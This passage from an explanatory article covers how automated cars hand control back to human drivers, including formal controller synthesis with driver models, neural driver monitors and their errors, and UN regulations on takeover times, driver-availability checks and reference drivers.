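Calinescu and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidate controllers. For each candidate, a model checker calculated the expected risk, nuisance and progress over a four-hour drive. The search took 99 seconds on a small desktop computer and produced a set of controllers with different trade-offs that a manufacturer could choose from.

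These values describe each controller accurately within the model, but better controllers may exist, because a search with a population of 7,000 and 1,000 iterations could have examined at most one in 40 million of the possible controllers. The risk score depends on the numbers the designer assigns to each combination of attentiveness and speed, and is not a probability of crashing.

The driver's rates are the weakest part of the model. A designer can measure how long software takes to act, but Calinescu and colleagues found little data on how long drivers take to become inattentive. They suggest collecting it through experiments or in-car recorders, and possibly adapting the controller to each driver. Estimating a lapse rate to within about 20%, at 95% confidence, takes roughly 100 lapses, or 17 hours of driving in the example above. The model also needs separate recovery rates for each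 combination of alerts and speed.

Calinescu and colleagues consider DeepTake accurate enough for the controller because the car can stop safely by itself if the driver does not respond. A good controller would make such stops less frequent. The project also tested a proof of concept in a driving simulator at the University of Virginia, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safe-SCAD demonstrator project final report*.

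### When the monitor is wrong

The 2021 chain treats the driver's attention level as known, but any monitor makes mistakes. Suppose a driver recovers in 10 seconds with an alert and in 60 seconds without one, and the monitor gives no alert for one lapse in ten. The average lapse then lasts 15 seconds, and the driver is inattentive 2.4% of the time, compared with 1.6% if the monitor caught every lapse.

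*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to include such mistakes. The extended method, DeepDECS, uses test data to count how often the neural network mistakes each level of attentiveness for another. It builds these error rates into a chain that moves in discrete steps. The controller responds to the level the network reports, but the risk depends on the driver's actual level.

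DeepDECS can also check each prediction as it is made, by testing whether the network is at least 80% confident or whether small changes to the sensor readings would alter its answer. The controller can then act more cautiously when a prediction fails a check. Calinescu and colleagues proved that adding a check never makes the best available controller worse. Even a check that was always wrong would help, because the controller could trust the predictions that failed it and be cautious about those that passed.

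DeepDECS was applied to a car with three alerts on a 45-minute trip, with limits on the expected risk and nuisance. It found controllers that met both limits, whereas none of the controllers obtained by assuming that the network was always right did so. Adding the confidence check brought the results much closer to what a perfect monitor would allow, and the second check made little further difference.

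The guarantee still depends on error rates measured on a quarter of DeepTake's small simulator dataset. Calinescu and colleagues warn that the controller may break its limits if conditions change, and give the example of a vision system trained in summer and then used in snow. Drivers who have owned a car for months may differ just as much from volunteers in a simulator.

*Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) addresses this limitation with a version of DeepDECS that creates new controllers while the system is running. Its case study is a robot, and adapting a car to its driver in this way would be harder because the car can rarely check whether a driver it rated as attentive really was. The clearest evidence comes when the car issues a transition demand, which may not happen for weeks.

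### Learning a driver model from a simulation

Designers can learn a model of the driver from a cognitive simulation instead of writing one by hand. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) started with a driver simulated in ACT-R, the cognitive architecture described earlier. A full ACT-R model appears to be too complex for current tools that construct controllers, so they extracted a simpler model from the simulation.

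The simulated driver followed another car along a single lane and chose how much to accelerate or brake based on the time headway, which is the gap to the car in front divided by the driver's own speed. The learning algorithm gave the driver sequences made up of four possible headway levels and recorded its responses. It treated two sequences as leading to the same state if the driver's responses to everything that might follow were the same. It then compared the resulting state machine with the simulated driver on random sequences and corrected any differences. The final machine had 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each combination of state and headway level.

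This approach can explore rare situations that recordings of real traffic may not contain. However, random comparisons can miss an unusual response, and the learned machine only approximates the simulated driver.

The next step is to model driving as a game between the automation and everything it cannot control, including the driver, the car in front and sensor errors. Software identifies the states from which the automation can avoid a collision whatever its opponents do within the model. If the starting state is one of these, the software can construct a winning strategy. In the car-following example, the strategy was to do nothing when the headway was safe, give the driver a hint when it became short and brake when it became critical.

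If there is no winning strategy, the designer can either give the automation more power, for example by letting it brake as well as warn, or refine the model of the driver. A coarse model might allow the driver to ignore any hint, while a finer one might show that the driver ignores hints only when looking away from the road. A safe strategy might then exist, but the car would need a camera to tell where the driver is looking. The analysis can therefore show what the car must be able to sense and do.

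A winning strategy may also fail against the full simulated driver, which can do things that the learned machine cannot. Hajnorouzi and colleagues propose running the strategy with the simulated driver, adding any sequence that leads to a failure to the learning data, and then learning a new machine and strategy. They have not yet applied this refinement loop, and they cannot guarantee that it will reach an answer.

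Their example shows that the approach is feasible, but the proof covers very little human variation. The learned machine always responds the same way to the same sequence, and they added its timing by hand. If the simulated driver is never distracted, the learned machine won't include distraction either. The ACT-R takeover model described earlier varied much less than real drivers, and a machine learned from it would also vary too little.

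The property they proved is also weaker than it may appear. It requires the car to stay behind the one in front until it reaches its destination, but a car that stopped forever would satisfy this too. The evidence that the car makes progress comes from example simulations.

### Combining hazard analysis with proof

A proof is useful only if the analyst has chosen the right property. *A Rigorous Iterative Analysis Approach for Capturing the Safety Requirements* (Alotaibi, Hoang and Butler, University of Southampton, 2023) addresses this by combining STPA, the hazard analysis method described earlier, with a formal method called Event-B. The unsafe actions that STPA identifies suggest requirements to prove.

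An Event-B model consists of variables, events that change them and invariants, which are statements that must always be true. An invariant might be that either the driver or the automation is always in control. The analyst proves that every event preserves it. The proof would fail for an event that switches off the automation, unless that event could happen only after the driver had taken over.

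This kind of proof can cover unlimited ranges of values because, unlike model checking, it does not need to visit every state. But Bolton and colleagues point out that theorem proving usually needs expert guidance and is less likely to reveal problems that nobody anticipated. Using STPA beforehand to search systematically for such problems partly makes up for the second weakness.

The doctoral thesis *A Rigorous Analysis Template Process to Capture the Safety Properties* (Alotaibi, 2024) applies the method to automated lane centring, with the driver-assistance software OpenPilot as a case study. The analysis starts with a very simple model and adds detail in layers, repeating the hazard analysis and updating the formal model each time. Later layers add functions such as driver monitoring and speed control.

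The last layer adds the driver's reactions. A timer gives the driver one period to respond before an alert and another after it. This makes the assumption about response time explicit, so an analyst can examine what the car must do when each period runs out. Only measurements of takeover times, not the proof, can show whether the periods are long enough for real drivers.

### Pessimistic and probabilistic guarantees

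Each of these methods proves a conditional statement. If the driver behaves in a way that the model allows, and the rest of the model is right, then the property holds. The probability of harm in a real takeover therefore has an upper limit:

*P*(harm) ≤ *P*(harm while the driver stays within the model) + *P*(driver does something outside the model)

A perfect proof can reduce the first term to zero but doesn't affect the second. If 1% of drivers are asleep and the model doesn't include sleeping drivers, up to 1% of takeovers could still end in harm.

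A more pessimistic model reduces the second term because it allows more behaviour. But there may be no controller that satisfies it, or only one that intervenes too often for anyone to want to use it. A probabilistic model can allow a small chance of failure so that the car is more useful, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of its rates. The guarantee also usually describes an average over many journeys, which may hide a few drivers who are inattentive much more often than the rest.

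Analysts can combine the two approaches by giving each rate a range. Suppose lapses occur once every 5 to 20 minutes and the alert takes 10 to 30 seconds to work on average. The driver could then be inattentive between 0.8% and 9.1% of the time. If the limit is 5%, the design fails in the worst case, although it would pass with the original estimates of 10 minutes and 30 seconds. To meet the limit across the whole range of lapse rates, the alert would have to work in less than 16 seconds on average. The 2021 Safe-SCAD paper lists controllers that tolerate such variation among its plans for future work.

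A designer can also model different parts of the same takeover in different ways. For the lorry, the designer could treat the driver as an unrestricted opponent until the first input, because the car can stop without help. After that, the designer could use measured probabilities that the driver brakes too gently or swerves into another vehicle. The guarantee would then depend on how well people drive after taking over, but not on how quickly they respond.

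## Human drivers written into vehicle regulations

Regulators also have to decide how far a car may depend on its driver. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h while the driver does something else. They may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The regulation makes assumptions about both the real driver, who may be watching a film, and an imaginary attentive driver whose performance the automation should match.

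### Ten seconds to respond

For a planned event such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the transition demand early enough to wait for the driver and still stop by itself before the exit. For roadworks, missing lane markings or a fault, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The demand must combine a visual signal with sound or vibration. Within 4 seconds it must become more insistent and, if the car is moving, include vibration. The car must also switch off any film or game on its own screens. It cannot switch off a phone in the driver's hand, and handheld devices caused one of the longest delays in takeover experiments.

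If the driver does not respond, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand. It switches on its hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s². At 108 km/h, the car covers 300 m in 10 seconds and needs another 113 m to stop, so it must issue the demand at least 413 m before a planned exit. At 130 km/h, the distance is about 524 m.

Some people will need longer than 10 seconds; in the lognormal example, about 0.3% of responsive drivers do. Regulation 157 allows this because the car must keep driving safely while it waits, and must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or blocked lane from any speed at which it operates. In the lorry example, the car could start braking after 7.5 seconds or earlier, because avoiding an obstacle is part of its normal driving, not a minimal risk manoeuvre.

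The exception is a severe failure, such as a loss of power or a brake fault, when the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately. The regulation allows for the car no longer meeting all the requirements in this situation, and only requires it to "aim at" a safe handover. How quickly the driver takes over matters most in these cases, because the 10 seconds are not guaranteed.

Other provisions deal with mistakes that drivers make during a takeover. Pressing the brake slows the car but does not switch the automation off unless the driver is also holding the wheel, so the car does not end up with nobody steering. When the automation switches off, it must not hand over to a simpler system that continues to steer or control the speed, which reduces the risk of mode confusion. If the driver's own input is about to cause a collision, the car is allowed, but not required, to weaken or ignore it.

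### Checking that someone is available

The car must issue a transition demand if the driver unfastens the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also detect at least two separate signs within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or the use of a control. If it cannot, it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand.

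Under these limits, a driver who nods off just after passing the checks could go unnoticed for 30 seconds, then sleep through 15 seconds of warnings and 10 seconds of transition demand. The car could travel for 55 seconds with the driver asleep, or about 2 km at 130 km/h, before starting the minimal risk manoeuvre. Manufacturers can choose stricter checks, and the delay does little harm as long as the automation is working.

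A driver can count as available without watching the road, and the car checks for attention separately at the moment of handover. If the driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a demand, the automation may switch off only once it has confirmed that the driver is attentive. Drivers count as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or turning their head mainly towards the driving task. A driver can also take over by steering firmly enough, and the force and duration required depend partly on whether they seem attentive. The three drivers who hit pedestrians in Lu's experiment would have passed these checks.

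### Two reference drivers

Regulation 157 requires the automation to avoid any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Where the regulation has no specific rule, the car must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". An annex provides two reference drivers as guidance on which collisions such a driver could prevent. Both are simple simulations that can brake but not steer. They apply when a vehicle cuts in, when the vehicle ahead moves aside and reveals an obstacle, and when the vehicle ahead brakes hard.

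The annex calls them performance models 1 and 2, but "threshold driver" and "anticipating driver" describe them better. The table shows how each one responds when another vehicle cuts in.

| | Threshold driver (model 1) | Anticipating driver (model 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of danger | The other vehicle's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane | The vehicles' paths are converging and the gap is shorter than a calculated safe distance |
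| Time to judge the risk | 0.4 s | None |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Further condition | Less than 2 s to collision | None |
| Braking | 7.6 m/s², reached in 0.6 s | Up to 4 m/s² for a developing risk and 6 m/s² for an imminent one |

The 0.75-second delay and the 10-second wait are compatible because they apply to drivers in different states. A fallback user may have to put down a book, find the wheel and work out what is happening. The reference driver is already watching the road with a foot ready to brake, and the 0.75 seconds begin only after that driver has recognised the danger. A longer wait gives the person in the car more time to take over, whereas a longer reaction time for the reference driver makes the standard easier for the automated system to meet, because more collisions count as unpreventable.

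The anticipating driver's safe distance depends on its own speed *u* and the other vehicle's speed *w*, in metres per second:

safe distance = 0.75*u* + *u*²/(2 × 4) − *w*²/(2 × 7) + 2

This is the distance it covers before reacting, plus the distance it needs to stop gently, minus the distance the other vehicle would need to stop in an emergency, plus a 2 m margin. A shorter "unsafe" distance is calculated using harder braking of 6 m/s² instead of a gentle stop, and leaves out the margin. As the gap shrinks from the first distance to the second, its braking increases gradually from zero to 4 m/s². The method is a form of fuzzy logic, which grades a danger from 0 to 1 instead of treating it as present or absent.

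Suppose the reference driver is travelling at 30 m/s and a car in the next lane at 20 m/s. The safe distance is 108 m and the unsafe distance is 69 m, before the model adds 2 m to each. If the other car is 90 m ahead when it starts to drift towards the reference driver's lane, the anticipating driver brakes at about 2 m/s². The threshold driver does not brake until the gap is 20 m, 2 seconds before the collision.

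The threshold driver's fixed delays are a particular problem when another car cuts in quickly. Suppose both cars are 1.8 m wide and start in the middle of lanes 3.5 m wide. If the other car moves sideways at 0.5 m/s, it is 0.1 m over the lane marking when the threshold driver can first brake. At 1.5 m/s, it is 1.25 m over the marking and already in the driver's path.

For some cut-ins, Regulation 157 has a stricter rule that does not depend on a reference driver. If the other vehicle keeps a constant, lower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the automation must avoid a collision whenever

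time to collision > *v*/12 + 0.35 s

where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second and the time is measured when the other vehicle's tyre is 0.3 m over the marking. In the 1.5 m/s example, suppose the other car is 12 m ahead at that moment and 10 m/s slower. The collision is 1.2 seconds away and the limit is 1.18 seconds, so the automation must avoid it. The threshold driver would hit the other car at a closing speed of about 27 km/h. An inadequate reference driver therefore does less damage here than it would if it were the only standard.

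### Tested on 38 near-crashes

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) was the first study to compare either reference driver with people in real emergencies. It used 38 near-crashes from SHRP 2, the recordings of everyday driving in the United States mentioned earlier. In each, a slower vehicle cut in and the driver braked in time. The researchers reconstructed both vehicles' movements from video, then replaced the driver's braking in the simulation with each reference driver's response.

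| | Threshold driver | Anticipating driver |
|---|---|---|
| Near-crashes in which it braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Timing compared with the person | Later in 27 of 34 | Earlier in 28 of 38 |
| Median difference | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The other vehicle was moving sideways relatively fast in all three crashes, as expected from the fixed delays. In 14 of the 38 events, the vehicles would not have touched even if nobody had braked, so the threshold driver crashed in three of the 24 events that tested it, a higher rate than three in 38. With so few events, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%.

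The comparison slightly favours the human drivers, because a set of near-crashes includes only drivers who avoided a crash. This probably makes little difference, since only three of the 685 cut-ins from which the researchers drew their sample were crashes. They also excluded drivers who steered and those whose distraction had contributed to the event. About two-thirds of the remaining drivers were under 35. Olleja and colleagues believe that the group was closer to average than to "competent and careful", and may even have been slightly less safe than average. If so, a careful reference driver should have braked before most of them, but the threshold driver braked after most of them.

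The anticipating driver has the opposite fault. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds before the person did, and in one it braked for a vehicle two lanes away. Its early braking matters even though it never crashed. Suppose a vehicle wobbles within its lane and two seconds later suddenly cuts in. A reference driver that braked at the wobble has already dropped back, so it avoids a collision that a careful person might not. The regulation would then class the collision as preventable and hold the machine to a higher standard than a person.

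Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed the anticipating driver. They argue that a careful driver sees a risk developing and slows down calmly, instead of waiting until only hard braking will do. They had earlier compared both models on drone recordings of everyday motorway traffic. According to Olleja and colleagues, that comparison also found that the anticipating driver often braked for vehicles that never crossed the lane marking. The objection about wobbles would stand even if the developers replied that their model is meant to judge dangerous situations, not to drive a car in ordinary traffic, because dangerous situations often begin as ordinary ones.

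A benchmark that is too slow is the more serious error, because it could lead regulators to approve cars that crash where an ordinary driver would not. One that is too quick mainly makes approval harder, or encourages manufacturers to build cars that brake too readily. The anticipating driver is therefore the safer choice until someone builds a better one, but Regulation 157 lets manufacturers use either as guidance. Olleja and colleagues recommend making reference drivers respond to urgency, for example through the other vehicle's sideways speed, and testing them on both crashes and near-crashes.

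### Global rules without a fixed reference driver

Regulation 157 covers only lane-keeping systems on roads like motorways. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for automated driving in general, including for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States endorsed them. The rules take two forms because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries that don't, such as the United States.

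Neither was binding on manufacturers worldwide by early December 2026. UN News (2026) expected entry into force within about a month of adoption, but in a formal notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still calls Regulation 185 a draft. It will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months, so the earliest possible date is the end of January 2027.

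A global technical regulation has no common starting date. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a vote establishes the regulation, and each country then begins its own process for adopting all or part of it. A country that cannot do so must explain why in writing. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and plans to take comments until July 2027.

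Both sets of rules require the automation to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but neither includes a simulated driver to compare it with. Instead, each manufacturer must present a safety case (a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence) for review by an approval authority or other assessor (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems current state of play*, 2026). The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring the vehicles after they go on sale.

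Draft guidance gives manufacturers wide freedom in applying the standard. Under a proposed wording summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they should explain what they take "competent and careful" to mean and how they allow for differences between countries. They may use a reference driver, compare the system's behaviour with how a careful person would behave, or combine several methods, and no method is presumed better than the others. If they use data on real drivers, they should select and interpret it appropriately. The guidance adds no obligations, and the UN forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

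### When is a fallback user "suitably engaged"?

The new rules also cover cars that hand control to a fallback user. The car must assess whether the user is available, and should complete a handover only if the user is "suitably engaged". The criteria include contact with the steering wheel and gaze directed to "the driving task relevant area", a phrase from a May 2026 amendment recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

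That wording could penalise good driving. A driver about to steer around a lorry should look at the mirrors and over their shoulder as well as at the road ahead, and Regulation 157 explicitly accepts a glance at the mirrors. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, proposed allowing drivers to look towards several relevant areas. They also proposed replacing the requirement for contact with the wheel with a requirement to be in a physical position from which the person can operate the controls.

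Their other proposals, which GlobalAutoRegs also lists, would fill gaps that could matter more:

- If the user is not suitably engaged when the time for the handover runs out, the car must cancel it and bring itself to a safer condition, such as a stop.
- The car must reduce its control gradually as the person takes over, and may increase it again if the vehicle is not responding safely.
- The user must have shown an appropriate response to the transfer of control, as well as looking in the right direction.
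- Films and games that the car provides must stop when the handover begins.

Regulation 157 already has versions of the first and last of these for its own systems. The requirement for an appropriate response is the most promising addition, because it tests what the person does instead of inferring readiness from their eyes. But a driver can respond promptly without having seen the lorry, so someone still has to define "appropriate".

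### Driver assistance with hands off the wheel

UN Regulation 171, which applies to Level 2 systems, requires drivers to monitor the surroundings and the system permanently, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. There is therefore no equivalent of the 10-second wait, and drivers are expected to catch silent failures.

In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed expanding what assisted driving systems may do. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reports that a car may start a manoeuvre such as overtaking without asking the driver to confirm it, and that drivers may keep their hands off the wheel on motorways. The main safeguard is that the car checks whether the driver is looking ahead.

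ETSC objects that drivers pay less attention as automation becomes more capable, yet remain legally responsible for everything the car does. It also argues that a camera cannot detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it. It wants an EU agency to investigate crashes involving such systems, because no central body in Europe collects reports of these crashes the way NHTSA does in the United States.

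In Regulation 171, regulators argue that driver assistance makes driving more comfortable and reduces the driver's workload by stabilising or manoeuvring the car. The regulation also forbids these systems from making roads less safe or weakening the driver's control. There is a reasonable case for checking drivers' eyes instead of their hands, because hands-on-wheel checks are easy to fool and a camera may well catch phone use sooner.

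But the two checks detect different problems, and removing one does not improve the other. A driver whose hands are in their lap needs extra time to reach the wheel, which matters if the car suddenly steers the wrong way. ETSC's point about daydreaming also agrees with what Carsten and colleagues found. Lower workload is a benefit on a long journey, but it may also lead drivers to stop supervising. Measuring how quickly drivers correct an unexpected steering error after weeks of hands-off driving would help to settle the dispute.

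### Fixed numbers or justified goals

The main advantage of a fixed number is that anyone can check it. Olleja and colleagues could show that the threshold driver brakes too late because Regulation 157 publishes its delays and thresholds. Every manufacturer also faces the same test, and an approval authority needs less expertise to apply it. But a published number can be wrong for years before anyone changes it. Olleja and colleagues note that the regulation does not explain where the threshold driver's values came from, although the Japanese car industry has published some background.

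Fixed numbers also suit only the situations they were chosen for. Two simulated drivers who can only brake are of little use for judging how a car should behave at a junction full of cyclists. Writing a reference driver for every such situation would take many years, so it makes sense for rules that cover nearly all roads to set a goal and require manufacturers to justify how they meet it.

Manufacturers might choose reference drivers that suit their cars. Suppose one manufacturer's reference driver reacts in 0.75 seconds and another's in 1.5. If a vehicle cuts in while travelling 10 m/s slower than the car behind it, the second driver needs an extra 7.5 m to avoid a collision. The second manufacturer could therefore class some collisions as unpreventable that the first has to prevent, and both could say they had used a competent and careful driver. An assessor would need enough data and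 expertise to notice, and the public might never see the argument.

Authorities could reduce this risk without returning to a single formula. They could require manufacturers to publish any reference driver they rely on and show how it performs in a shared set of real crashes and near-crashes, as Olleja and colleagues did. A fixed minimum still makes sense where its purpose is to protect users rather than to model how drivers behave, because a manufacturer that wants to give a fallback user less than 10 seconds to take over has a commercial interest in finding that people respond quickly.

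The new rules are likely to change as evidence accumulates. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, calls them a beginning rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology. The UN working group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with drafts due by January 2028 and January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. By then, the first safety cases may show how much manufacturers differ in interpreting the rules' hypothetical human driver.
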